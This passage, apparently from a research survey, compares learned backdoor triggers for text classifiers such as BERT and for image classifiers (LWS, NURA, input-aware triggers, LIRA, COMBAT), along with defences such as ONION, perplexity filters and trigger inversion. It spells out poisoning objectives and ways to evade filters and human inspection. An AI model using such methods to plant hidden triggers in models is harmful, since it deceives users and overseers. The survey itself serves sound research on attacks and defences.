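| | RIPPLES | 90.7 | 100 | 17.8 |
| | RWS | 89.3 | 55.2 | 41.1 |
| | LWS | 88.6 | 97.2 | 92.9 |
| AG's News | None | 93.1 | – | – |
| | RIPPLES | 92.3 | 100 | 64.2 |
| | RWS | 89.9 | 53.9 | 32.2 |
| | LWS | 92.0 | 99.6 | 95.3 |

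Without a filter, the inserted tokens outperformed LWS on every dataset. They also reduced clean accuracy less than LWS did on SST-2, where LWS lost 1.7 points against the clean model. LWS lost 1.1 points on AG's News and nothing on OLID. Results with BERT-large were similar, with a loss of 2.5 points on SST-2.

Filtering with ONION reverses the order, but learning is only part of the reason. Across the three datasets and both model sizes, the filter lowered the success rate of RIPPLES by 17.5 to 82.2 points and that of LWS by 2.7 to 4.5 points. RWS, which learns nothing, also lost less than 7 points in four of the six tests. ONION looks for words whose removal makes the text more fluent. Removing an inserted "cf" restores the original sentence, but removing a substituted verb leaves the sentence incomplete. Replacing words therefore gives an attack some protection however the replacements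 are chosen. Learning made the clearest difference before filtering, when the success rate of LWS on SST-2 was 42 points higher than that of RWS.

### What people noticed

A human reader can check a text in ways that ONION cannot. Qi and colleagues poisoned 50 OLID texts with each attack and mixed each poisoned set with 150 untouched texts. Three annotators decided by majority vote whether a person had written each text or a machine had altered it.

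The annotators found 46 of the 50 RIPPLES texts but only 19 of the 50 LWS texts. They also wrongly flagged 27 clean texts in the RIPPLES test and 18 in the LWS test. Their F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned texts found with the share of flagged texts that were poisoned, was 74.8 for RIPPLES and 43.7 for LWS.

LWS texts were thus much harder to spot, but annotators still did better than chance. About half of the texts they flagged in the LWS test were actually poisoned, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing. Odd wording is also relatively easy to hide in offensive posts, as the false alarms suggest. The annotators never judged whether a poisoned text kept its original meaning.

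### What the inserter learned to write

On AG's News, the inserter often replaced "says" with "speaks" or "utters", "new" with "fresh", "brisk", "bracing" or "refreshing", and "is" with "ranks", "lies", "remains" or "exists". Qi and colleagues take this variety as a sign that the inserter responds to context. It may, but the variety is weak evidence. The scoring formula depends on position and the final choice is random, so the same word could receive different substitutes even if the inserter ignored the surrounding words.

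Some replacements are plainly wrong, such as "weeks" for "years" of legal wrangling and "load keys" for "stock options". Sharing sememes is a loose test of synonymy; "year" and "week" pass it because both are units of time. Such an error doesn't change the topic of a news story, but in a film review it can change the sentiment, and the target label may then be correct.

The success rate rose with the number of words replaced, from above 75% for texts with few replacements to nearly 100% for those with many. The attack therefore works somewhat less well on short texts or texts with few replaceable words.

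Qi and colleagues also replaced HowNet with WordNet, a thesaurus that lists synonyms directly but offers fewer. The ASR hardly changed on OLID (96.7% with WordNet against 97.1% with HowNet) or AG's News (99.0% against 99.6%). On SST-2, which has the shortest sentences (19 words on average), it fell from 97.2% to 92.1%. With ONION applied, the SST-2 figures were 76.6% with WordNet and 92.9% with HowNet. Some of LWS's strength thus comes from the size of its dictionary. Since HowNet's extra candidates include pairs such as "years" and "weeks", part of that strength may come from substitutions that change the text's meaning.

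### How much of the gain comes from learning

Qi and colleagues conclude from the gap between LWS and RWS that learning the trigger is necessary. But RWS is probably a weak baseline. It swaps each word for its rarest substitute, so the poisoned texts contain many different rare words, most of which appear only a few times in training. SST-2 has 6,920 training examples, and only about 690 of them are poisoned. A rule that always made the same few swaps, such as "says" to "utters", would repeat each one far more often. Comparing LWS with such a rule, and with random choice from the candidates, would better test whether learning is necessary, because the 42-point gap only measures LWS's lead over RWS.

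A cleaner test keeps the inserter's design but turns off its learning. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test of its own attack, NURA. NURA gives each text to GPT-2, an early language model, which writes a next sentence to serve as the trigger. Gumbel-Softmax passes the victim model's gradients back to GPT-2, so GPT-2 learns to write sentences the victim recognises more easily. Unlike LWS, NURA has a fidelity term, which penalises GPT-2 for drifting from its original word probabilities. Another term trains the victim to ignore a trigger sentence that GPT-2 wrote for a different text.

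With GPT-2 frozen, the ASR was 89.8% on SST-2, 90.2% on AG's News and 87% on OLID. Training GPT-2 raised these figures to 93.8%, 94.3% and 94.2%, a gain of four to seven points. A 42-point benefit from learning looks unusual by comparison, although the two attacks differ too much for this result to replace the missing LWS experiment.

LWS's reported attack success rate does not show how often its poisoned texts would also fool a model with no backdoor. An inserter can lower the victim's loss by teaching the victim a trigger or by finding words that push any sentiment model towards "positive". The second method produces ordinary adversarial examples, and researchers first developed sememe-based substitution for adversarial attacks.

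The distinction has mattered for other text attacks. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave poisoned SST-2 texts to a BERT model trained only on clean data. The model assigned the target label to 8.9% of texts with a rare-word trigger, 25.5% of texts with the syntactic trigger of *Hidden Killer*, and 80.0% of texts rewritten in a Biblical style. A backdoored model reached 94.7% on the Biblical-style texts, so the backdoor itself contributed less than 15 points. Shen and colleagues found that rewriting sometimes changes a text's true label and sometimes produces language unlike anything in the training data. They propose subtracting the clean model's rate from the ASR. Without that subtraction, it is unclear how much of LWS's 97.2% ASR comes from the backdoor.

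### Re-tests by other researchers

LWS also had a high success rate in OpenBackdoor, a toolkit that Cui, Yuan and colleagues built to run 12 text attacks and five defences under common conditions (*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, 2022). On SST-2, LWS reached an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 91.6%. The benchmark is not fully independent, because two senior researchers worked on both LWS and OpenBackdoor.

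Cui and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor survives when a user downloads the model and trains it further on clean data. After an attack on SST-2 and clean training on IMDB, a larger set of much longer film reviews, LWS kept an ASR of 77.1% and RIPPLES fell to 16.8%. The learned word combinations seem to survive further training better than a rare token does, but review length may explain some of the difference. IMDB reviews average 232 words, so LWS can replace dozens of words where RIPPLES still adds only a few tokens. On offensive-language data, the better method depended on which dataset was attacked and which was used for clean training. LWS kept an ASR of at least 92% in both orders, while RIPPLES fell to 3.9% in one and stayed at 100% in the other.

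The benchmark results give much weaker support to the claim of invisibility. On film reviews, LWS raised perplexity by 2,066 on average, against 351 for RIPPLES. A separate sentence-encoding model scored the similarity in meaning between original and poisoned texts at 50 out of 100 for LWS and 93 for RIPPLES. LWS did far better on hate-speech data, with a similarity of 97 and a perplexity increase of 173.

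Zhou and colleagues, who were proposing a competing attack, found the same weakness. The texts they generated with LWS from SST-2 had an average perplexity of 3,098, compared with 359 for the originals. In one example, LWS turned the negative review "No movement, no yuks, not much of anything" into "Hey motion, hey yuks, not a of cosmos". The result is gibberish and loses two of the negatives that made the review negative. The finding is hard to dismiss as bias against a rival method, because a team with a stake in LWS also measured a steep rise in perplexity.

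Zhou and colleagues then tried three defences on SST-2. Besides ONION, they used back-translation, which translates each text into Chinese and back before classifying it. They also tried a plain perplexity filter that rejects a whole text if its perplexity is too high, with the limit set to reject no more than 5% of clean development texts. All figures are percentages:

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR after ONION | ASR after back-translation | Poisoned texts that pass the perplexity filter |
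|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | 100 | 32.9 | 65.3 | 89.6 |
| Syntactic trigger | 98.1 | 98.1 | 83.1 | 99.0 |
| LWS | 98.9 | 92.5 | 63.6 | 26.2 |
| NURA, frozen generator | 89.8 | 89.3 | 76.0 | 99.9 |
| NURA | 93.8 | 93.1 | 83.5 | 99.9 |

The ONION result for LWS almost exactly matches the original 92.9%. Back-translation weakens the attack more, presumably because a translator replaces "utters" with an ordinary word such as "says".

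The perplexity filter stops about three quarters of the LWS texts, so the attack could succeed at most 26% of the time even if every remaining text fooled the model. On AG's News, the filter let through only 1.6% of LWS texts. Yet it missed most of the RIPPLES texts that ONION handles well. Both defences use perplexity, but ONION removes one word at a time. If a sentence contains eight strange words, removing any one of them leaves seven, while the simpler whole-text filter counts all eight together. Spreading the trigger over many words therefore helps LWS evade ONION but makes it easy for the whole-text filter to catch.

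### Learned substitutions against a fixed syntactic rule

RIPPLES is an easy baseline to beat once a filter is in place. The syntactic trigger of Qi and colleagues is harder to beat because it is a fixed rule that produces fluent text.

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the syntactic trigger matched LWS without a defence and beat it on SST-2 against all three defences. Against ONION, the syntactic trigger's success rate was 98% on all three datasets, while that of LWS fell to between 89% and 93%. LWS did better after a defence only against back-translation on AG's News, with 83.2% to the syntactic trigger's 80.4%. The two attacks changed the meaning of texts by similar amounts.

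The syntactic trigger's figures need the correction that Shen and colleagues propose, which is to subtract the rate at which a clean model assigns the target label to the same texts. On SST-2, subtracting the clean model's 25.5% from the 98.2% they measured for the backdoored model leaves about 73 points. The correction is small on AG's News and OLID, where a clean model assigned the target label to only 6.0% and 3.8% of the syntactic texts. The figures for LWS may well need a similar correction.

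The fixed rule also requires less of the attacker, who only needs to release a poisoned dataset, as Cui and colleagues point out. The published results for text classifiers show that a learned trigger can beat a crude rule that draws on the same words, but they give an attacker little reason to prefer learned substitutions to a good fixed rule.

### Text triggers and defences since LWS

Later attacks have tried to adapt the trigger without making the text less fluent or needing access to the victim model. BITE, one of the test attacks in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), searches the training data for words that already occur more often with one label than another. It adds such words step by step, using replacements and insertions that a language model suggests as natural in context. BITE optimises its trigger words using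 the dataset's statistics, so it needs no gradients from the victim.

*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) also uses Gumbel-Softmax, but on program code and with gradients from a surrogate model. All the trigger's tokens change together, as in LWS. Its loss includes two terms for the correctness of the code, whereas LWS uses its dictionary for this kind of constraint.

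Surviving ONION is now weak evidence that an attack is hard to detect. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports ONION tests of several attacks on current language models. On AG's News, an attack called CBA kept an ASR of between 26% and 50%, depending on the model, while another called Sleeper stayed at 100% on every model. ONION looks for single odd words, so it has little to detect when the trigger is a style or a sentence structure.

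Some defenders have therefore turned to trigger inversion, which searches the model itself for a trigger and can be done before any poisoned text arrives. PICCOLO, a method in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), inserts an unknown word into sample sentences and trains that word's embedding. Like LWS, it relies on the fact that a language model accepts embeddings that belong to no word. The report also covers DBS, a related method tested on 1,584 models from the TrojAI programme and 120 models with stealthier backdoors. Removing backdoors with the triggers DBS recovered cut the ASR from 98.7% to 5.8%.

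Inversion works best when a few words have nearly the same effect as the whole trigger. *CLIBE* (2024) tested this for the syntactic attack on SST-2 by collecting the most common phrases in its paraphrases. Even "when you" and "if you" together reached an ASR of only 63%, and PICCOLO and DBS usually fell short of their detection thresholds. The outcome depended heavily on which clean sentences the defender used in the search. The wording of LWS triggers varies even more, so LWS should cause the same difficulty.

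Other defences, such as the one in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), examine the victim model's internal features instead of the fluency of the text. CUBE, from Cui and colleagues, trains a model on the suspect dataset, groups the examples by their internal representations, and drops the small groups. At 10% poisoning on SST-2, it cut the syntactic attack's ASR from 86.1% to 45.6%. Removing every poisoned example would have cut it to 32.5%. ONION had no effect in the same test. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) also starts from a poisoned dataset and uses a large language model to generate triggers for repairing the classifier. Neither CUBE nor BadLLM-TG suits LWS in its original form, because the attacker hands over a finished model and keeps the poisoned texts.

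## Networks that generate a separate trigger for each image

Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an image inserter doesn't need the blended words that LWS uses during training. It can be an ordinary neural network that outputs the trigger as a grid of numbers, and the attacker can pass the victim model's gradients directly back to it. The difficulty is making the trigger vary between images. A network that takes the image as input can generate a different trigger for each one, but it tends to produce the same trigger for all of them unless the attacker's loss function prevents this.

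### Generators that never see the image

The backdoor generating network of Salem and colleagues is a small network that passes a list of random numbers through layers of 64, 128 and 128 units. A final layer produces a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel value in the patch. The attacker then pastes the patch at one of a few allowed positions.

If the attack has several target labels, each label needs its own region of the image, because the patch does not indicate a label. A conditional version of the generator takes the target label as a second input and produces different patches for different labels, so the labels can share positions. On CIFAR-10, it still reached a 100% attack success rate (ASR) with 16 possible positions, but ASR and clean accuracy dropped sharply when the patch could go anywhere. On handwritten digits, it reached 100% ASR with a patch five pixels wide, but needed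 triggers on 30% of the training images.

Both generators vary the patch at random, regardless of the image it is placed on. A defender who finds one triggered image can therefore copy its patch onto other images and see the model give them all the same label. Nguyen and Tran tried to make triggers that each work only on the image they were generated for.

### Tying each trigger to one image

The inserter in Nguyen and Tran's *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* is an encoder-decoder network. The encoder summarises the image on coarser and coarser grids, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The decoder expands this summary back to full size, so each output value can depend on a large part of the image. One such network produces a pattern $p(x)$, and a second produces a mask $m(x)$ with values between 0 and 1. The inserter combines them with the image:

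$$g(x) = (1 - m(x)) \odot x + m(x) \odot p(x)$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. Nguyen and Tran train the mask network beforehand and freeze it to keep training stable, so they train only the pattern network jointly with the classifier.

For each training image $x$, the attacker picks one of three modes at random:

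| Mode | Probability | Image shown to the classifier | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | $x$ | True label |
| Attack | 10% | $x$ with its own trigger | Target label |
| Cross-trigger | 10% | $x$ with the trigger of another image, $x'$ | True label |

Suppose the target label is "airplane". The classifier must label a frog image "airplane" if it carries the trigger generated for that image, but "frog" if it carries a trigger generated for a cat image. The classifier therefore has to check whether the trigger matches the image, not just whether a trigger is present.

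The attacker also adds a diversity loss, which compares the distance between two images with the distance between their patterns:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert}{\lVert p(x) - p(x') \rVert}$$

For two images 10 units apart, the loss is 2 if their patterns are 5 units apart and 100 if the patterns are 0.1 units apart. The loss grows without limit as the patterns become identical.

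### Why the generator collapses to one trigger

If training uses only the attack mode, the easiest solution is a single pattern for every image. The classifier learns a repeated pattern faster than a changing one, and the generator can produce it without using its input. When Nguyen and Tran removed the diversity loss and the cross-trigger mode in training on CIFAR-10, the generator gave every image the same pattern, and the attack behaved like BadNets.

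Removing only the cross-trigger mode left clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) unchanged, but cross-trigger accuracy fell to about 10%. Since one in ten CIFAR-10 test images belongs to the target class, this means that a trigger generated for one image caused the model to assign the target label to nearly every other image. Triggers that look different can therefore still be interchangeable, and trigger inversion easily detected this version of the attack.

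Removing only the diversity loss had the worst effect. The generator again produced one pattern, and accuracy stayed at 10% in all three modes, no better than guessing among ten classes. Nguyen and Tran attribute the failure to contradictory demands on the classifier, which has to give the same triggered image its true label in one mode and the target label in another.

The generator could resolve the contradiction by varying its patterns, but variety lowers the loss only once the classifier has learned to match patterns with images, and it cannot learn that while all the patterns are the same. The diversity loss probably helps by forcing the patterns apart from the start. The contradiction does not fully explain the failure, however, because four fifths of the training images are clean and carry no conflicting labels, and the classifier should still have learned to recognise those.

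### A reliable trigger, but a large one

With the full objective, the attack gave these results, in percent:

| Measure | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB (traffic signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.54 | 94.65 | 99.27 |
| ASR | 99.54 | 99.32 | 99.84 |
| Cross-trigger accuracy | 95.25 | 88.16 | 96.80 |

The test images were new to both networks, so the generator and the classifier had learned a general way of matching triggers to images. The matching is imperfect, since on CIFAR-10 the classifier was 6.5 points less accurate on images with another image's trigger than on clean images. Using the cross-trigger mode more often narrowed this gap. Cross-trigger accuracy rose from 80% to 93% as the mode's probability rose from 2.5% to 50%.

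Nguyen and Tran concede that the patterns look unnatural. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured how much triggers change CIFAR-10 images in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, using the Euclidean length of the change with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The length was 5.96 for the input-aware trigger and 2.37 for a BadNets patch. A change of length 5.96, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, would shift each one by about 27 of its 255 brightness steps.

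The input-aware attack also needed more poisoned examples than BadNets. Tang and colleagues built backdoors that affect a single source class of 5,000 images. With 500 poisoned images, the input-aware attack reached an ASR of 98.1% and BadNets reached 99.97%. With 25, the input-aware attack reached 20.1% and BadNets 38.9%.

Tang and colleagues argue that an image-specific trigger has to be large because it must carry enough information for the model to relate it to the image. This is plausible, but their comparison does not isolate the cause. The joint loss has no term that keeps the pattern faint, so training did little to favor smaller changes.

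### LIRA: noise under a strict limit

LIRA, the attack by Doan and colleagues, imposes such a limit. Its inserter adds noise $\delta_\phi(x)$ computed from the image, and no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$g_\phi(x) = x + \delta_\phi(x), \qquad \max_i |\delta_\phi(x)_i| \leq \varepsilon$$

A network can satisfy such a limit by construction, for example by squeezing each output into the range from −1 to 1 and multiplying it by $\varepsilon$. Doan and colleagues found that a plain encoder-decoder performed about as well as a U-Net, which adds direct links that carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder.

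Doan and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.005 in LIRA, which limits the change to a CIFAR-10 image to a Euclidean length of at most $0.005 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.28$, less than a twentieth of the input-aware trigger's. Image-specific triggers can evidently be very small, but LIRA's task is easier because its objective includes neither a diversity loss nor a cross-trigger mode. Doan and colleagues describe the noise as different for every image and show amplified examples, but they do not test whether one image's noise also works on another. Nguyen and Tran's experiment without the cross-trigger mode gives reason to suspect that it might.

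### LIRA's training procedure

The nested problem that LIRA tries to solve calls for the best inserter for every possible classifier, which is far too much to compute. Doan and colleagues approximate it by keeping two copies of the generator. The active copy, $\phi$, supplies the triggers that the classifier trains on. The working copy, $\hat\phi$, keeps improving in the background. For each small batch of images, the procedure has three steps:

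1. Make a trial copy of the classifier, $\hat\theta$, by moving $\theta$ one step in the direction that lowers the loss on clean images and on images with the working copy's triggers.
2. Update the working copy so that its triggers have a lower attack loss on the trial classifier: $\hat\phi \leftarrow \hat\phi - \gamma \nabla_{\hat\phi}\, \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta; g_{\hat\phi}(x), y_t)$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.
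3. Discard the trial classifier and update the real one, $\theta$, on clean images and on images with the active copy's triggers.

After $k$ batches, the working copy replaces the active one and the cycle starts again. In the experiments, $k$ batches made up one full pass through the training data, and the attacker made 50 such passes. The trial classifier lets the generator adapt to the classifier as it would be after first adjusting to the new triggers.

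After 50 passes of joint training, a second stage freezes the generator and trains only the classifier, on clean and triggered images. This stage is ordinary backdoor training with a fixed trigger function. Doan and colleagues added it because the first stage alone gave good clean accuracy only on MNIST, where an ordinary classifier needs two or three passes through the data, compared with several hundred on the other datasets.

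Doan and colleagues expected training to stall if updates alternated rapidly between the generator and the classifier. Keeping the triggers fixed for a whole pass addresses this problem. Every change to the generator alters the triggered images that the classifier has just learned, and the classifier's decision boundary shifts to fit the new ones, sometimes at the expense of accuracy on clean images.

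Step 2 lowers the classifier's loss on triggered images, so each generator update makes the poisoned examples easier for the classifier. Doan and colleagues, in keeping with their comparison to adversarial networks, instead describe each update as adding "more difficult" examples. The size limit makes it harder to label clean images correctly as well, because it keeps each triggered image very close to a clean one that needs a different label. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the more abruptly the classifier's output has to change between the two.

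### A small gain in success over a fixed warp

Doan and colleagues compared LIRA with WaNet, the fixed warp. They tested attacks with a single target label, and also all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger moves each image to the class after its true one. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Dataset | WaNet, one target | LIRA, one target | WaNet, all-to-all | LIRA, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
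| MNIST | 99 | 100 | 95 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99 | 100 | 93 | 94 |
| GTSRB | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99 | 100 | 58 | 59 |

Clean accuracy differed by at most a point. With one target class, the fixed warp leaves room for a gain of at most two points, and rounding may overstate that gap, since Nguyen and Tran report 99.55% for WaNet on CIFAR-10. The largest gain is four points, in the all-to-all attack on MNIST. The all-to-all figures on Tiny ImageNet are low because the classifier must identify the true class before it can pick the next one, and it classifies only 58% of clean images correctly.

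*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) also found a small difference between LIRA and WaNet. Without a defence, LIRA reached 91.5% and WaNet 90.3% on a ResNet18 network. On VGG16, LIRA reached 98.3% and WaNet 96.7%. The reported uncertainties of 0.8 to 1.6 points are about as large as these gaps.

### The image inspection test

LIRA's clearer advantage is that its triggers are harder for people to spot. For each attack, Doan and colleagues paired 25 traffic-sign images with triggered copies. They explained to 40 inspectors how the attack worked, then asked them which of the 50 images were genuine. The inspectors mistook 60.8% of LIRA's triggered images for genuine ones, compared with 38.6% of WaNet's.

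An error rate above 50% might suggest that the inspectors did worse than chance on LIRA. Their answers on the clean images explain the figure. They misjudged 40.0% of those, so they called 60.0% of them genuine, almost exactly the share for triggered images. The same conversion for all five attacks gives:

| Attack | Triggered images called genuine (%) | Clean images called genuine (%) |
|---|---|---|
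| Pasted patch | 8.7 | 93.9 |
| Blended image | 1.4 | 89.9 |
| Artificial reflection | 2.3 | 86.9 |
| WaNet | 38.6 | 82.6 |
| LIRA | 60.8 | 60.0 |

The inspectors tended to call images genuine, and they could not tell LIRA's triggered images from clean ones. With WaNet, they called clean images genuine more than twice as often as triggered ones. The usual comparison of how often they called triggered images genuine, 60.8% for LIRA and 38.6% for WaNet, therefore understates LIRA's advantage.

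Traffic signs may have been a hard case for WaNet because warping makes a round sign slightly less round, which Doan and colleagues mention as a clue that inspectors could use. The test also did not include any very faint fixed patterns, such as two of the triggers in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which change no pixel value by more than 2 or 3 brightness steps out of 255. LIRA's limit is somewhat stricter, but these patterns are also barely visible. The inspection test shows that LIRA's noise is invisible to people, but not that a trigger has to be learned to be invisible.

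### What rounding does to faint noise

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. LIRA's limit of 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals $0.005 \times 255 \approx 1.3$ of these levels. The generator's output is not a whole number, so saving a triggered image changes the trigger.

If the generator adds 0.4 to a pixel with a value of 120, the file still stores 120. If it adds 0.9, the file stores 121. Rounding erases every change below half a level and turns every larger one, up to the limit of 1.3, into one level. A generator that pushes most pixels close to the limit would therefore lose little, while one that relies on many smaller changes could lose most of its trigger.

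Doan and colleagues report no test on rounded images, and one of their results suggests that they measured success on unrounded ones. They tried limits from 0.001 to 0.1 and found no significant difference in performance. At 0.001, the largest possible change is about a quarter of a level, so saving the image to an 8-bit file would restore the clean image exactly, leaving no trigger for the backdoor to respond to. The inspectors probably saw rounded images, because an ordinary screen displays whole levels. The paper may therefore have measured success and invisibility on slightly different images.

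Some researchers include rounding in their experiments. The fixed patterns of 2 and 3 levels come from a study that rounds every triggered image to 8-bit precision, to imitate what a real attacker would have to do.

In *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022) restrict the generator to whole-level changes in pixel values to avoid rounding errors, which they note matter when the changes are about one level. Their network, similar to a U-Net, outputs the probabilities of raising and lowering each pixel value by 1. A random draw then picks +1, −1 or no change.

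A draw among three options has no useful gradient. Text triggers pose the same problem, which LWS handles with Gumbel-Softmax. Zhong and colleagues instead train a tiny separate network to imitate the draw, freeze it, and pass the gradients through it. They also penalise the number of changed values and strengthen the penalty as training progresses.

The attack reached an ASR of 99.87% on traffic signs while changing 0.73% of pixel values, and 99.96% on a face dataset while changing 2.13%. Clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on each. Without the penalty, the generator changed close to half of all pixel values. When the penalty was too strong, the classifier failed to learn the backdoor. A classifier can learn a trigger made of the smallest changes an 8-bit file can hold, as long as the attacker accounts for rounding during training.

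### What compression does to it

Lossy compression changes images far more than rounding pixel values to whole levels does. JPEG, for example, represents each 8-by-8-pixel block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. It usually rounds the finest patterns most coarsely, and faint triggers tend to lie in that fine detail.

Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, tested three invisible attacks by compressing the poisoned dataset before the victim trained on it. With a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 77.58% for WaNet, which warps images; 44.17% for BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours; and 12.53% for FTrojan, which adds faint wave patterns. WaNet did best, probably because a warp moves whole shapes, but its ASR fell to 16.74% with a MobileNetV2 classifier. Removing fine detail from only the triggered test images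 also lowered the ASR considerably.

In *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a version of LIRA on neural networks that compress images. The backdoor makes a triggered image take up far more space when compressed. On one network, LIRA's triggered images took 5.91 bits per pixel. Reducing the colour depth from 8 bits to 5 lowered this only to 5.40, but medium-quality JPEG compression lowered it to 0.99. Blur and added noise also weakened the attack.

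Part of the trigger survives the reduction to 5-bit colour, even though the trigger is much fainter than the steps of about eight levels between colour values. The faint change pushes some pixels over the border between two steps, and each of those pixels then moves by a whole step. Blur and JPEG instead remove fine detail across the whole image. The exact figures do not carry over to LIRA's original setting, because they come from a compression network rather than a classifier, but they are the most direct evidence of how well its noise withstands these changes.

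The larger input-aware triggers are much sturdier. Smoothing each CIFAR-10 image over 3-by-3 squares cut clean accuracy from 94.65% to 69.30%, but the ASR stayed above 99%. Nguyen and Tran's all-to-all version rules out the possibility that a model with a single target label just gives blurred images that label by mistake, because success there depends on recognising both the image and the trigger. After smoothing, the all-to-all attack succeeded on 66.63% of triggered images and the model recognised 68.37% of clean ones, so the trigger still worked on almost every image that the model could recognise.

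Besides making the trigger larger, an attacker who controls training can help it survive compression by preparing the model. In *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), three ordinary triggers had success rates of 6.63%, 85.58% and 54.73% after JPEG compression. Training the model to respond the same way to compressed and uncompressed versions of a triggered image raised all three to about 99%. Yu and colleagues adapted both the trigger and the model by choosing wave patterns that survive processing and then training on processed images. On the network described above, triggered images made with their original method took 0.80 bits per pixel after medium-quality JPEG compression. Those made with the adapted method took 2.53, still well below the 6.07 without compression. LIRA's attacker also controls training and could do the same, but the noise might then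 need a looser limit than 1.3 levels.

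## Learning a trigger without access to the victim's training

An attacker who can only release data gets no gradients from the victim's training. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because finding the best trigger requires the victim model, which does not exist until someone trains it on data containing the trigger.

An attacker without access to the victim's training usually learns the trigger on a surrogate model and then releases a poisoned dataset. The attack works only if the model the victim later trains on that dataset responds to the trigger as the surrogate did. Most of these attacks are clean-label.

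In the simplest design, the attacker trains the surrogate once on clean data and freezes it. Narcissus, as *SAGE* (2026) describes it, uses a surrogate trained on public images of other kinds plus the target class, and searches for one noise pattern that pushes any input strongly towards that class. *Mirage* (2026) similarly uses a frozen surrogate to optimise a trigger against models that detect cars in laser scans. Unlike the victim, a frozen surrogate never trains on the trigger. COMBAT addresses this by alternately updating the surrogate and the trigger.

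### Alternating between a generator and a surrogate

COMBAT's inserter is a U-Net that computes noise from each image. It removes the highest frequencies from the noise, adds the rest to the image and slightly blurs the result. These steps make the trigger harder to detect from fine-grained artefacts. In the main experiments, Huynh and colleagues limit the noise to 10 of the 255 brightness steps.

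Each training step takes a small batch of images and makes two updates. The surrogate update puts the trigger on some target-class images, leaves every label correct, and adjusts the surrogate's parameters $\theta$ to lower

$$\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{clean}} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y) \;+\; \sum_{x\,\in\,P} \mathcal{L}(\theta; g_\phi(x), y_t)$$

Here $P$ contains only images whose true label is already $y_t$. This step imitates what the victim will later do with the poisoned dataset. The generator update then holds the surrogate fixed and adjusts $\phi$ to lower

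$$\sum_{x} \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta; g_\phi(x), y_t) + \lambda\,\lVert \delta_\phi(x) \rVert + \mu\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_0; g_\phi(x), y)\Big]$$

This sum covers images of every class. The first term is the attack loss, and the second penalises large noise $\delta_\phi(x)$. The third uses a separate classifier $\theta_0$, trained only on clean data, which should still give the triggered image its true label $y$.

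Suppose the target label is "bird". The surrogate trains on triggered birds labeled "bird", but the generator's loss falls only if the surrogate also classifies triggered frogs and trucks as "bird". The generator therefore has to produce a trigger that the surrogate learns to associate with "bird" from bird images alone, and that then changes its predictions on other images. Turner and colleagues found that an ordinary patch often doesn't have this effect.

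When training ends, the attacker discards the surrogate, runs the generator over a selection of target-class images and releases the dataset. Huynh and colleagues tested the poisoned dataset on new victim models with the surrogate's architecture. At a 5% poisoning rate, the ASR was 97.73% on CIFAR-10, 83.78% on ImageNet-10 (ten classes of larger ImageNet photographs) and 99.84% on CelebA (face photographs). Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CelebA stayed within 0.2 points of an unpoisoned model's.

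On CIFAR-10, the 5% rate means poisoning 2,500 images, which is half of the target class because every poisoned image comes from that class. With only 25 poisoned images and a looser noise limit of 16 steps, the ASR was 72.31%. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of just 6.08% for COMBAT with 20 images and a limit of 10 steps. The tighter limit probably explains much of the difference, but the result shows that the attack can fail when the attacker controls little data.

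Huynh and colleagues also compared alternating training against using a surrogate frozen after clean training. Alternation gave a clearly higher ASR on CIFAR-10 when the noise limit was tight. This fits the argument for joint optimisation, which is that a faint trigger depends more on what the model learns from the poisoned data, and a frozen surrogate was never trained on that data.

### Ruling out ordinary adversarial noise

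As with LWS, the inserter can lower its attack loss by producing ordinary adversarial examples, which need no poisoning. The loss includes the clean classifier $\theta_0$ to prevent this.

Huynh and colleagues tested the term by applying the finished triggers to CIFAR-10 models trained with and without poisoned data:

| Victim architecture | No penalty, clean training (%) | No penalty, poisoned training (%) | Penalty, clean training (%) | Penalty, poisoned training (%) |
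|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 (same as surrogate) | 91.29 | 94.72 | 6.60 | 97.73 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.54 | 93.91 | 13.66 | 98.70 |
| VGG13 | 79.81 | 93.17 | 4.61 | 97.10 |

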